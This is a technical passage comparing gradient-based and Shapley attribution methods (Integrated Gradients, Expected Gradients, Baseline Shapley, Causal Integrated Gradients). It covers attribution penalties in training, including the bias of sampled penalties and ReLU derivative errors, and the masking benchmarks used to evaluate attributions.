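(For the minimum, Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Baseline Shapley values. This is a mistake: neither feature raises the minimum while the other is zero, so each contributes 1 in one of the two orders and 0 in the other.)

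For a product of powers with a baseline of zero, IG divides the output among the variables in proportion to their exponents, while Baseline Shapley divides it equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* argues for IG using the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. At (2, 2), IG attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, while Baseline Shapley attributes half, a split the paper calls naive.

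The argument is weaker for yes-or-no features. If x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, then x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² are equal on every possible input. Baseline Shapley gives them the same attributions because it evaluates the model only at points where each feature has either its reference value or its input value. IG gives them different attributions because the line it integrates along passes through values between 0 and 1, which cannot occur.

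Baseline Shapley also evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. With a black reference image, these inputs combine black pixels with pixels from the photograph, and Sundararajan and Najmi consider them less realistic than the dimmed copies IG uses. With other photographs as references, Random Baseline Shapley uses collages of two photographs, and it isn't obvious whether these are less realistic than EG's blends of two photographs.

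Baseline Shapley needs only the model's outputs, so it works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients. But the number of groups of features doubles with each additional feature, so large inputs require sampling feature orderings. In EG, each gradient evaluation contributes to the estimates for all features.

### What the uniqueness theorems establish

Both families satisfy linearity and the dummy property, and in both, the attributions add up to the correct total. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the four classical axioms in the continuous setting. To single out one method, they add affine scale invariance, which requires that a feature's units and zero point not affect the attributions, and another axiom that differs between the two methods.

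For Baseline Shapley, the further axiom is demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls when feature i rises, raising feature i must not lower its attribution. IG violates this. For example, take min(x₁, x₂) with the reference (0, 0) and x₂ fixed at 1. At x₁ = 0.9, IG attributes the whole output of 0.9 to x₁. At x₁ = 5, the output is 1, but IG attributes none of it to x₁ because x₂ is the smaller of the two along the entire line from the reference to the input. Baseline Shapley attributes half of the output to x₁ in both cases, so the attribution rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

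The further axiom for IG is proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values. IG satisfies this in the last row of the table, where its attributions of 180 and 36 are in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the feature values. The Baseline Shapley values of 170 and 46 are not in that ratio.

Proportionality is appealing when the features are amounts of the same thing. If one investor puts in five dollars and another puts in one, and the profit depends only on the total, the first should get five times as much of the profit. It's less clear why proportionality should determine how to explain a model whose features are age, blood pressure and income. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* concedes that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Demand monotonicity is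 easier to defend when people read the explanations, since an attribution that drops to zero when a helpful feature increases would confuse them.

The proofs needed repair because Sundararajan and Najmi took their result for IG from the theory of cost sharing, which makes assumptions that do not hold for all networks. There are also counterexamples to an earlier claim, in the 2017 paper on IG, that IG is the only symmetric method among those that follow one path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* proves corrected versions of these results, which also cover ReLU networks wherever IG is defined. One characterises IG by linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, proportionality and the rule against negative attributions for functions that never decrease. Another uses only affine scale invariance and symmetry, but applies only to methods that follow a single path on which no feature reverses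 direction. This excludes baseline Shapley, which averages over n! paths.

These theorems show that anyone who accepts a particular list of axioms must use a particular method. They don't show that the axioms are right, and different lists lead to different methods, so uniqueness under one list is not by itself a reason to prefer EG. The theorems also don't determine which reference to use.

The characterisations of IG all assume one fixed reference, so they do not automatically carry over to EG. For example, a method could use IG if all references are identical and Random Baseline Shapley otherwise. This method is different from EG, but it also satisfies linearity, affine scale invariance and non-negativity, and its attributions add up to the output minus the mean reference output. It satisfies proportionality too, which applies only when every reference is zero.

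EG violates even a stronger version of proportionality that replaces the feature values with differences from the mean reference, so adopting that version would not help. Let f = (x₁ + x₂)² with the input (1, 1), and let (0, 0) and (1, 0) be equally likely references. IG gives (2, 2) from the first and (0, 3) from the second, so EG is (1, 2.5). The input differs from the mean reference by (0.5, 1), so the attributions would need a ratio of 1 to 2, but their ratio is 1 to 2.5.

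We can restore uniqueness by also requiring that the attribution for a distribution of references be the average of the attributions for its individual references. Any theorem that uniquely identifies IG for each reference then uniquely identifies EG for the distribution. But this requirement is essentially the definition of EG, so the theorem supports using IG for each reference but doesn't support averaging the results.

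### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The conditional rule can credit a feature that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi construct an example with f = x₂², so that x₁ has no effect. Almost all the data are split equally between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a tiny fraction is at (5, 5), the input to explain. The mean output is about 2.5, and the output at (5, 5) is 25. Only (5, 5) has x₁ = 5, so conditioning on x₁ = 5 raises the expected output to 25. Conditioning on x₂ = 5 has the same effect. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets the full increase of about 22.5, and each gets about 11.25 on average over the two orders. EG has the dummy property, so it gives x₁ zero.

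They found the same effect in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features, using data on 442 patients. The model had coefficients of zero for seven features, yet the conditional rule gave all seven nonzero attributions. They warn that an auditor might wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature.

Another difficulty is that the conditional rule requires data that match the input. If none of the input's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, any single feature identifies the input, and all features get equal attributions regardless of the model. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. One can average over similar examples instead of exact matches, but the results then depend on how similar the examples must be.

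Defenders of the conditional rule reply that the alternative also has a serious fault because it evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each rule suits a different purpose. They call Random Baseline Shapley interventional, because it changes some features and leaves the others alone, and call the conditional rule observational. Three of the four researchers also worked on EG.

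To illustrate the first purpose, explaining a particular model, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. Setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly the interventional attribution, so no other ranking could have lowered them faster.

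For the second purpose, learning about the world, they used gene activity in patients with a form of leukaemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activities plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to include one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by observational attributions recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by interventional ones, because a true cause left out of the lasso still received attribution through the genes correlated with it. The interventional ranking did about as well when they used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational attributions took six hours.

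Chen and colleagues also defend giving credit to features that a model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under observational Shapley values because it is correlated with the inputs. Similarly, the attributions could reveal that a model depends on a protected characteristic through other features after its developers have removed it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find such substitutes.

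For an attribution penalty, the interventional rule is usually the useful one. A developer who penalises a shortcut feature wants the penalty to vanish once the network no longer uses that feature. Under the conditional rule, the penalty might remain, and training could then lower it only by also stopping the network from using legitimate features that are correlated with the shortcut.

### GradientExplainer and GradientSHAP

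Users often meet EG under a name that refers to Shapley values. The shap package provides it as GradientExplainer, and Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, as GradientShap, which many papers write as GradientSHAP. Both compute EG's sampled average, with references drawn from a set that the user supplies. Both can also add random noise to the input, a step that is not part of EG's definition.

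SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 and defined with the conditional rule. Chen and colleagues note that, in practice, Lundberg and Lee approximated conditional expectations with interventional ones. According to the documentation of the two packages, their output approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the model is roughly linear between the references and the input.

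The independence assumption makes the conditional rule equal to Random Baseline Shapley, so a user who wants interventional values does not need it. The linearity assumption makes Random Baseline Shapley equal to EG, though linearity in each variable separately is enough. If the assumptions fail, drawing more samples does not close the gap between GradientExplainer's output and the SHAP values. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the only reference, GradientExplainer approaches (1/3, 2/3) as the number of samples grows, while the SHAP values are (1/2, 1/2). The software therefore estimates Aumann-Shapley values averaged over references.

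### Causal Integrated Gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, October 2026) brought the idea of being true to the data to gradient methods. It studies gene activity, where some genes regulate others. If a model predicts an outcome from a regulated gene, IG credits that gene but not the regulator that caused its activity. The paper's method requires a causal graph of which features influence which others, and uses it to pass credit back to the causes.

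For example, suppose the model is f = x₂, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1.5). Suppose also that x₁ causes x₂ and that the best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is x₁ itself. IG gives the attributions (0, 1.5). Causal Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the 1 it accounts for in the change in x₂, and x₂ with the remaining 0.5, so it gives (1, 0.5), which also sums to 1.5. For real data, the split comes from a second model trained to predict each feature from its direct causes.

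The method evaluates the network at the same points on the straight line as IG does, so it does not avoid unrealistic inputs between the reference and the input, although Michiels and colleagues describe it as routing the path along the causal graph. It differs from IG by attributing part of each feature's movement along that line to the feature's causes. It also violates the dummy property, since x₁ gets credit although the model does not use it.

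On simulated data with known causal effects, the method ranked the features that have no causes of their own almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values, an older method that also uses a causal graph, came close but took far longer, and IG did much worse. In a simulation of single cells, the method was also the best at finding the regulators that drove the process. On real cells treated with interferon-β, an immune signal, it ranked the responding regulators higher than IG did, while IG gave higher ranks to the genes whose activity had changed most. The causal graph for the real cells was only approximate. In tests, removing or reversing links in a causal graph made the results worse, but adding false links did little harm.

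Causal expected gradients, which uses many references, did worse than the version with one reference for the same number of gradient evaluations. Ordinary EG needs only one position on each line, but the causal version has to estimate the remainder's rate of change from neighbouring positions, and dividing the evaluations among many references leaves too few positions on each line. Michiels and colleagues recommend the approach for finding causes in the data, not for debugging a model, which is where the dummy property is useful.

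## How an attribution becomes part of the training loss

Explaining a trained network with expected gradients (EG) uses fixed weights. Training with EG takes more computation because the weights change at every step, so each step requires new attributions and their derivatives with respect to the weights. EG makes this practical by estimating an average from a few random samples instead of computing it exactly, but the noise in the samples changes what the penalty measures.

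### The objective and its reading as a prior

Let Φ(θ, X) be a table of attributions for the weights θ and the training inputs X, with one row per example and one column per feature. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ; X, y) + λ · Ω(Φ(θ, X))

where L is the task loss, y the correct answers and Ω the penalty function. If Ω is the sum of the squares in one column, for example, it penalises the use of one feature.

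Completeness means that the EG attributions for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus its mean output over the references. If the task loss keeps the outputs where they are, lowering one feature's attribution must raise the total for the others. Input gradients have no fixed total, so they can all shrink together. Ross chose to shrink the input gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because a relevant feature's gradient should often be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

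The name "attribution prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior distribution describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before one sees the labels. Minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising the probability of the labels under Gaussian noise. When the task loss is a negative log probability, adding λΩ multiplies the probability by exp(−λΩ), which acts as the prior, and training looks for the most probable weights given both the labels and the prior. A penalty of λ times a squared attribution then corresponds to the belief that the attribution is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/(2λ). For λ = 50, the standard deviation is 0.1. Erion and colleagues similarly relate their penalty on absolute differences between neighbouring pixels to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero.

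This reading helps with designing penalties, but it shouldn't be taken too literally, because the attributions depend on the training inputs as well as the weights, and developers choose λ by trying out values rather than by examining their beliefs. Fel and colleagues instead start with a hard limit, minimising the task loss while keeping the penalty below a tolerance ε. They approximate this with the same weighted sum, and note that a finite λ may not enforce the limit exactly.

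### One training step

The procedure of Erion and colleagues has these steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of training examples and compute the task loss.
2. Shift the batch by one place, so that each example x lines up with another example, which becomes its reference x′. Repeat with other shifts until each example has k references.
3. For each pair, draw α uniformly between 0 and 1 and form the blend z = x′ + α(x − x′).
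4. Run the network on z and compute the input gradient of the output to explain.
5. Multiply the gradient by x − x′, feature by feature, and average over the k references. The result is the estimated attribution.
6. Apply Ω, multiply by λ and add the result to the task loss.
7. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and update them.

Shifting the batch avoids reading extra data, as long as k is smaller than the batch size. With k = 1, every training example serves as a reference once per epoch (one pass through the training data). The batches must be well shuffled, since a batch with only one class would supply references from only that class. In the experiment on handwritten digits, Erion and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, when they computed the attributions.

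To illustrate steps 3 to 7, let f = w·x₁x₂ be an invented model with a single weight w = 1, and let the input be (2, 3), the reference (0, 0) and α = 0.2. The blend is (0.4, 0.6), where the input gradient is (0.6w, 0.4w). Multiplying by the differences 2 and 3 gives the attributions (1.2w, 1.2w). If Ω is the square of the first attribution, the penalty is 1.44w², whose derivative with respect to w is 2.88 at w = 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.288 to the gradient of the task loss.

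### Double backpropagation

Step 7 differentiates a loss that already contains a derivative. When a weight θⱼ changes, the attribution to feature i changes at the rate

∂Φᵢ/∂θⱼ = average over the samples of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂²f(z)/∂θⱼ∂xᵢ ]

The last factor is a mixed second derivative, which measures how much a change in the weight alters the slope of the output with respect to the feature. In the example, the mixed derivative for w and x₁ is 0.6, so the attribution to x₁ changes at the rate 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The square of the attribution changes at the rate 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.88, as before.

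A table of all mixed derivatives would have one entry for every combination of a weight and a feature, which is far too many for an image network. Software does not need the table. For one sample, let uᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂Ω/∂Φᵢ and hold these numbers constant. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights is then the gradient of the single number

Σᵢ uᵢ · ∂ᵢf(z)

and one more round of backpropagation computes it for all weights at once.

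In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) describes the method as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep. The deeper network's forward pass consists of the original forward pass, which computes the output, followed by the original backward pass, which computes the input gradient. Double backpropagation runs backward through both, starting with the original backward pass.

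Etmann also counts the large linear operations, such as matrix multiplications, that carry signals from layer to layer. For a network with L layers, ordinary training needs 2L − 1 of them. A penalty on the input gradient of the loss raises the number to only 4L − 1, because it can reuse parts of the ordinary pass. A penalty on the gradient of another output raises it to 5L − 2. EG can reuse less, since it evaluates the network at blends instead of training examples. Etmann does not treat this case, but by the same method of counting, each reference adds 4L − 1 operations. A step with k references therefore needs roughly 1 + 2k times as many operations as an ordinary one. Erion and colleagues correctly say that k = 1 needs only one additional gradient call, but training must also differentiate that gradient, so the number of operations roughly triples.

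### What one sample gets right and wrong

For w = 1, the sampled attributions in the example are (1.2, 1.2), while the exact values are (3, 3). The sampled attributions sum to 2.4 instead of 6, so completeness fails. In general, a sample at α gives (6α, 6α), which is correct only at α = ½. The average over α is (3, 3), so the estimate is unbiased, but it is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 for each attribution.

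Hesse and colleagues explain the loss of sensitivity (a) by noting that a sample may equal the input gradient times the input, which can be zero for a feature that matters. For example, for the function min(x, 1) at x = 2 with the reference 0, every α above ½ puts the blend in the flat region and gives an attribution of 0, while every α below ½ gives 2. The exact attribution is 1, the average of the two, and no single sample equals it.

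A penalty can still be useful when single-sample attributions don't satisfy the axioms, because training takes many steps. In the earlier toy model, the output rises from 0 to 1 between x₁ = ¼ and x₁ = ¾. An input-gradient penalty is zero for this model because the data contain only the values 0 and 1, where the gradient is zero. With the input 1 and the reference 0, EG evaluates the gradient at a random point in between. Half of the samples fall on the steep part and give an attribution of 2, and the rest give 0, so the penalty is nonzero in half of the draws for such pairs even with k = 1. This advantage over input gradients doesn't depend on accurate attributions at each step.

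### Why the sampled penalty is biased

If Ω were linear, the noise would average out over many steps. But most penalties contain squares, absolute values or ratios, and applying such a function to a noisy estimate usually changes the average. Suppose that one sample of an attribution is 3 or −1 with equal probability. The true attribution is 1 and its square is 1, but the average of the squared samples is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. For independent samples, the general formula is

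average of (estimate)² = (true attribution)² + (variance of one sample)/k

The variance here is 4, so with k = 4 the squared estimate averages 2. For a penalty on the absolute value, which should also be 1, the averages are 2 with k = 1 and 1.125 with k = 4. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) gives the general rule that applying a strictly convex or strictly concave function to an unbiased but noisy estimate produces a biased result. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a convex or concave function with the function's value at the average.

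More training steps do not remove this bias. *Biased Stochastic First-Order Methods for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2020) studies how to minimise a function of an inner average that can only be sampled. With a fixed number of inner samples, the usual procedure amounts to stochastic gradient descent on an approximate objective. An EG penalty fits this description, with k as the number of inner samples, so a longer run approaches a minimum of the approximate objective rather than the intended one.

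For a squared penalty, the approximate objective in the formula above is the intended penalty plus λ/k times the variance of one sample. This has some direct consequences, which the papers on EG do not discuss.

In a linear model, the bias is harmless. Let feature i have coefficient w and variance σ², and let the inputs and references come from the same distribution. Averaged over the inputs, the intended penalty is λw²σ² and the sampled one is λw²σ²(1 + 1/k), so using k = 1 has the same effect as doubling λ.

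In a nonlinear model, the slope also varies along the line between reference and input, so the bias favours gradual changes over steep ones. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over half of the line, the exact attribution is 1 and the average squared sample is 2. If the whole rise happens within a tenth of the line, the exact attribution is still 1, but the average squared sample is 10.

The bias may help a developer who wants the network to ignore a feature. The exact squared penalty is zero whenever positive and negative contributions cancel, but the sampled penalty averages to zero only if practically every sample is zero, which means that the output doesn't respond to the feature on the lines where the feature's value changes. The bias is less desirable for a smoothness penalty, because noise creates differences between neighbouring pixels that the exact attributions don't have.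 Some of this noise may cancel, since all pixels of an image share the same reference and α.

Multiplying two independent estimates instead of squaring one removes the bias from a squared penalty. In the example, the four equally likely products are 9, −3, −3 and 1, which average to the correct value of 1. The product is noisier, with a variance of 24, while squaring the mean of the same two samples gives a variance of 12 but an average of 3. The method also doesn't work for absolute values or ratios. For the general problem, *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2023) proposes algorithms that reduce the bias by extrapolation and need fewer samples to reach a given accuracy. Erion and colleagues apply Ω to the plain average of the samples.

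### Whether one reference is enough

Erion and colleagues state that k = 1 is enough to regularise the attributions, because the errors average out over many training examples. In their test on synthetic data with 60 features, each attribution was close to its final value after 100 to 200 samples. They add that training with k = 1 usually draws tens of thousands of samples per epoch.

The 100 to 200 samples all belong to the same input and the same weights, whereas the tens of thousands are spread over as many inputs. The digit network trained for 60 epochs with k = 1, so it used only 60 references per image over the whole run, and the weights changed between them. Averaging over steps reduces the noise in the updates, but it averages the penalties, not the attributions used to compute them.

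The experiments used k = 1 for images, k = 10 for gene activity and k = 100 for patient records, so only the image experiments test the claim about k = 1. They support it to some extent, because the penalised networks had visibly smoother attributions when Erion and colleagues recomputed these with 100 samples after training. The patient networks trained on only 100 people, all of whom served as references, so hardly any randomness remained apart from α. Hesse and colleagues later repeated the patient experiment with several values of k, and the predictions improved as k grew. One reference can thus be enough to change a network's attributions as intended, but it doesn't always give the full benefit of the penalty.

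### What automatic differentiation misses in ReLU networks

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 as its input rises past zero. This causes a further error in the penalty's gradient, and drawing more samples does not remove it.

The following example, which is not a published result, illustrates this with a single unit. Let f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = 0.5, and let the reference be −1 and the input 1. There is only one feature, so by completeness its exact attribution is f(1) − f(−1) = 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. For small changes in the weights, the attribution equals w + b, so its derivatives with respect to w and b are both 1.

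Differentiating the samples instead gives a different result. Each sample is 2w if the unit is active at the blend and 0 if it is not. The unit is active for x above −0.5, which is three quarters of the line, so the samples correctly average 1.5. Software holds the unit's state fixed when it differentiates each sample, so an active sample has derivative 2 with respect to w and 0 with respect to b, and an inactive one has 0 for both. The derivatives therefore average 1.5 for w and 0 for b, instead of 1 and 1.

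The missing part is the movement of the kink, which lies at −b/w. Raising b moves the kink to the left, so the unit is active on more of the line and the attribution rises. The derivative of a single sample doesn't include this effect, because the sample's value changes only when the kink passes its blend, and there it jumps. Using more samples makes the estimate more precise, but it still omits the effect of the kink's movement.

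In this example, a step based on the computed derivatives still lowers the attribution, but in a two-layer network such a step can raise it. Let f(x) = ReLU(a · ReLU(2 − x) + 2.5) with a = −1. Between −1 and 1 this is the same function as before, so its attribution is again 1.5. The exact derivative of the attribution with respect to a is 1, but the derivative computed from the samples is −1.5. A penalty on the attribution would therefore increase a, and changing a to −0.9 raises the attribution to 1.6.

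Etmann reaches a matching result for penalties on input gradients in ReLU networks. If the penalty applies to the input gradient of a logit (a raw class score, before the conversion to probabilities), the penalty's gradient with respect to every bias term is zero. The result also holds for sampled EG, because each sample is an input gradient multiplied by a constant. Penalties on the input gradient of the loss do change the bias terms, because that gradient also depends on the network's output.

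Etmann is not very worried about the jumps. In a toy experiment with a 61-parameter network that learned a sine curve, the penalty for one example jumped as a weight changed, but the average over 256 examples was almost smooth. This averaging explains why training remains stable, but it does not restore the missing derivative. The penalty's derivative with respect to a bias term is zero for every example, so its average over a batch is zero too, even if many small jumps together give the average penalty a slope. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) similarly argues that in ReLU networks the sampled gradient can be unbiased but is not continuous, so estimates of second derivatives with respect to the weights based on it are biased.

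The remedy is a smooth activation function. If the slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, each sample on the rising part contributes to the derivative with respect to b, and the average is correct. But the rise must not be too sharp. Suppose that in the first example the slope rises evenly as wx + b goes from −0.05 to 0.05. One sample in twenty then has a derivative of 20 with respect to b, and the rest have 0. The average is correctly 1, but a training step with few samples will usually draw only zeros. If the slope rises as wx + b goes from −0.5 to 0.5 instead, half of the samples have a derivative of 2, and the average is still 1.

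Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, tested how much such second derivatives matter for another penalty, on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. They compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Without the penalty, both kinds of network reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the penalty's coefficient increased to 0.1, the GELU networks improved, while the ReLU networks got worse.

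They then changed only the second derivative that the software used. ReLU with an artificial smooth second derivative did nearly as well as GELU, and GELU with its second derivative set to zero did about as badly as ReLU. The functions and their first derivatives stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the second derivative caused the difference. Accuracy under the penalty also fell when they made GELU sharper and more like ReLU, in line with the calculation above. But second derivatives with respect to the weights may matter more or less than the mixed ones that an attribution penalty needs. Smooth activations are therefore a sensible precaution for EG penalties, but there is no direct evidence of how much they help.

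### Choosing the output to explain

A classifier offers several outputs whose attributions one could penalise, and their gradients differ greatly in size. With two classes, let p be the predicted probability of the correct class and s the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the difference between the two logits. If s has a slope of 1 with respect to some feature, calculus gives these slopes for other outputs:

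| Output | Slope | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Loss, −log p | −(1 − p) | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Sum of log probabilities, log p + log(1 − p) | 1 − 2p | 0 | −0.98 |

Drucker and Le Cun's original double backpropagation penalised the gradient of the loss. As the table shows, this penalty almost vanishes once the network is confident and correct, even if it relies on a shortcut. A penalty on the gradient of the probability does too. Ross penalised the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities over all classes, which worked best in the experiments. It was also slightly more stable than using only the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class switches at the decision boundary. With two classes, this penalty is nearly at full strength for confident predictions but vanishes at p = 0.5.

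EG is less sensitive to this choice to the extent that predictions for blends are less confident than those for real examples. Hesse and colleagues use the logit of the correct class. Fel and colleagues use a class logit or, for language models, a preference margin, which compares two responses. A margin has an advantage over a single logit because adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the logits (s, 0) and (0, −s) give the same predictions, but in the second case the logit of the first class is constant, so no feature receives any attribution. Training could therefore reduce a penalty on that logit's attributions without changing the predictions, but it could not do so if the penalty used the difference between the logits, which is s in both cases.

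### The scale of the attributions

Training can also reduce some penalties by making all attributions smaller. Halving all logits halves their attributions without changing the predicted class. It also halves the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions, although the attribution map looks the same. Erion and colleagues therefore divide each map by its standard deviation before they apply the smoothness penalty. Their sparsity penalty doesn't need this step because it is a ratio in which the scale cancels. Normalising would be a mistake for a penalty meant to bring a feature's attribution to zero, because that penalty must depend on the attribution's size.

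Attributions to concepts inside a network can shrink in another way. In EG on raw inputs, the factor x − x′ comes from the data, and training cannot change it. Fel and colleagues study penalties on internal activations, where the corresponding factor measures how strongly the network represents the concept. Training can shrink this factor by changing the earlier layers, so the penalty may remove the concept from the representation when the developer only wanted the output not to depend on it. Developers can prevent this by treating the factor as a constant during backpropagation.

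### Joint or alternating training, and the choice of λ

For images, Erion and colleagues added the penalty to the task loss and minimised the sum. For gene activity, they trained the network without the penalty for 120 epochs, then for five more epochs alternated between steps on the task objective and steps on the penalty. With plain gradient descent and small steps, alternating has almost the same effect as minimising the sum. The two methods can differ more with optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. If each objective has its own Adam optimiser, multiplying the penalty by a constant hardly changes its updates, so the penalty's weight λ loses most of its effect and the number of steps on each objective controls the balance.

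Ross recommends choosing the penalty weight λ so that the task loss and the penalty have a similar order of magnitude. Erion and colleagues followed this advice for gene activity, where a weight of 100 made the two terms about equal at the start. For the patient records, they tried 121 values from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁵ and kept the one that gave the best predictions for 100 validation patients.

For the images, they wanted the smoothest attributions that still left the network reasonably accurate. They tried 20 values of λ from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹, each ten times the one before, and chose the one that gave the smallest penalty while keeping accuracy within 10% of the unpenalised network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this was λ = 0.001. A stricter limit of 1% gave 0.0001. Raising λ to 0.01 reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. They measured accuracy on the test images instead of a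 separate validation set, so the test set was not reserved for the final evaluation.

Hesse and colleagues searched for λ separately for each attribution method, which is fairer than giving all methods the same value. They tried five values between 0.01 and 100 and found that 0.1 worked best for input gradients and 1 worked best for EG with one reference. They kept λ = 1 when they increased the number of references, k. But the sampled penalty changes with k, so the best λ may change too. For a squared penalty on a linear model, going from k = 1 to k = 32 at the same λ reduces the average penalty by almost half. The size of the change is unknown for the sparsity ratio, the penalty they used, so a new search at each k would have made the comparison cleaner.

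## Tests of attribution quality on models that are already trained

The axioms do not guarantee that attributions describe a real network faithfully, so researchers also test attribution methods on trained networks. Nobody knows the correct attributions for such a network, so researchers mostly use indirect tests, by removing the features with the highest attributions and measuring how much the output changes.

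### How a masking test works

The usual procedure has these steps:

1. Compute the attributions for one input and rank its features by them.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with an uninformative value, the mask, and record the output.
3. Continue down the ranking until every feature is masked.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of masked features and measure the area under the curve.
5. Average the area over many inputs.

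For example, let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at the input (5, 3, 1), with zero as the mask. The output is 9. Masking the features in the correct order, largest first, leaves 4, then 1, then 0, and the area under the curve is about 3.2. The reverse order leaves 8, 5 and 0, and the area is about 5.8. A smaller area is better when the top-ranked features are masked first, but a larger area is better if the test masks the lowest-ranked features first. Work on images usually calls the first version deletion. Insertion instead starts from a fully masked image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

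### The original benchmark

Erion and colleagues used 18 versions of this test, which come with the shap package. Each version either keeps or removes features, ranks them by positive, negative or absolute attribution, and replaces masked features with their mean, a value resampled from the data, or a value imputed from the other features. All 18 combinations are scored so that larger is better.

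The data were synthetic, with 60 features and a label that is a linear function of them. In one dataset the features were independent, and in the other some groups of three had a correlation of 0.99. For the correlated data, they trained on 900 samples and tested on 100. These are some of the scores with mean masking:

| Method | Keep positive, correlated | Keep positive, independent | Keep absolute, correlated |
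|---|---|---|---|
| EG | 3.731 | 4.096 | 0.906 |
| IG | 3.667 | 4.055 | 0.905 |
| Input gradient | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.838 |
| Random ranking | 0.033 | −0.152 | 0.593 |

On the correlated data, EG beat IG on 17 of the 18 metrics and lost the other by 0.919 to 0.920. On the independent data, it came first on all 18, although two of its scores equaled IG's to three decimals. EG's lead over IG was small, about 2% on most of the correlated metrics and 7% at most. Its lead over the input gradient was much larger on the metrics that use signed attributions, where the gradient did little better than a random ranking.

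The linear label explains most of the second gap. A network that has learned a linear function well is nearly linear, so its input gradient is close to the list of coefficients. But a feature with a coefficient of 3 lowers the output when its value is below the mean, and the gradient does not show this. If features are above and below their means equally often, the gradient has the wrong sign about half the time. It does much better when only the absolute size matters. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value minus its mean would have been a fairer comparison, and in an exactly linear model this product equals EG. The benchmark provides no evidence that EG handles saturation better, because a linear function has no flat regions.

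Linearity may also explain why IG came so close. The features have a mean of zero, so if IG's reference was the common choice of all zeros, it was nearly equal to the mean of EG's references. In a linear model, the two methods then give nearly the same attributions.

Erion and colleagues report that EG's advantage is significant, with p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ in a one-tailed binomial test. This is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin, 19/2¹⁸. The test treats the metrics as independent trials, but all 18 use the same data and the same attributions, and several are near duplicates. Keeping the positive features and removing the negative ones both raise the output, and EG scored 3.731 and 3.759 on these two metrics. Keeping the negative features and removing the positive ones both lower it, and EG scored 3.615 and 3.612. If the 18 metrics amounted to only three independent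 trials (raising the output, lowering it, and absolute size), EG would have a 1/8 probability of winning all three by chance. Repeating the benchmark with new datasets and newly trained networks would show how reliable a 2% lead is.

### How many references an estimate needs

Erion and colleagues obtained their figure of 100 to 200 references on the correlated dataset. They computed attributions for all 1,000 samples, using the same samples as references, and compared these with estimates from fewer references. The mean absolute difference had nearly levelled off in that range, so they used 200 references for the benchmark.

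A near-linear model is an easy case for measuring convergence. In a linear model, the position α on the line has no effect, so the only error comes from the sampled references, whose average differs from the true mean. With 100 independent references, the difference is typically 10% of the feature's standard deviation, and with 200 it is about 7%. In an image network, the slopes also vary along each line, so convergence can take longer.

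Hesse and colleagues measured the convergence of IG on AlexNet, an early image network, by comparing estimates that used 1 to 256 steps with one that used 300. They found that 128 steps were enough and assumed the same number for EG. That assumption is optimistic, because IG's steps are evenly spaced along one line, while EG also has to average over random references. Halving the error from this sampling takes four times as many references.

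### One sample against a full estimate

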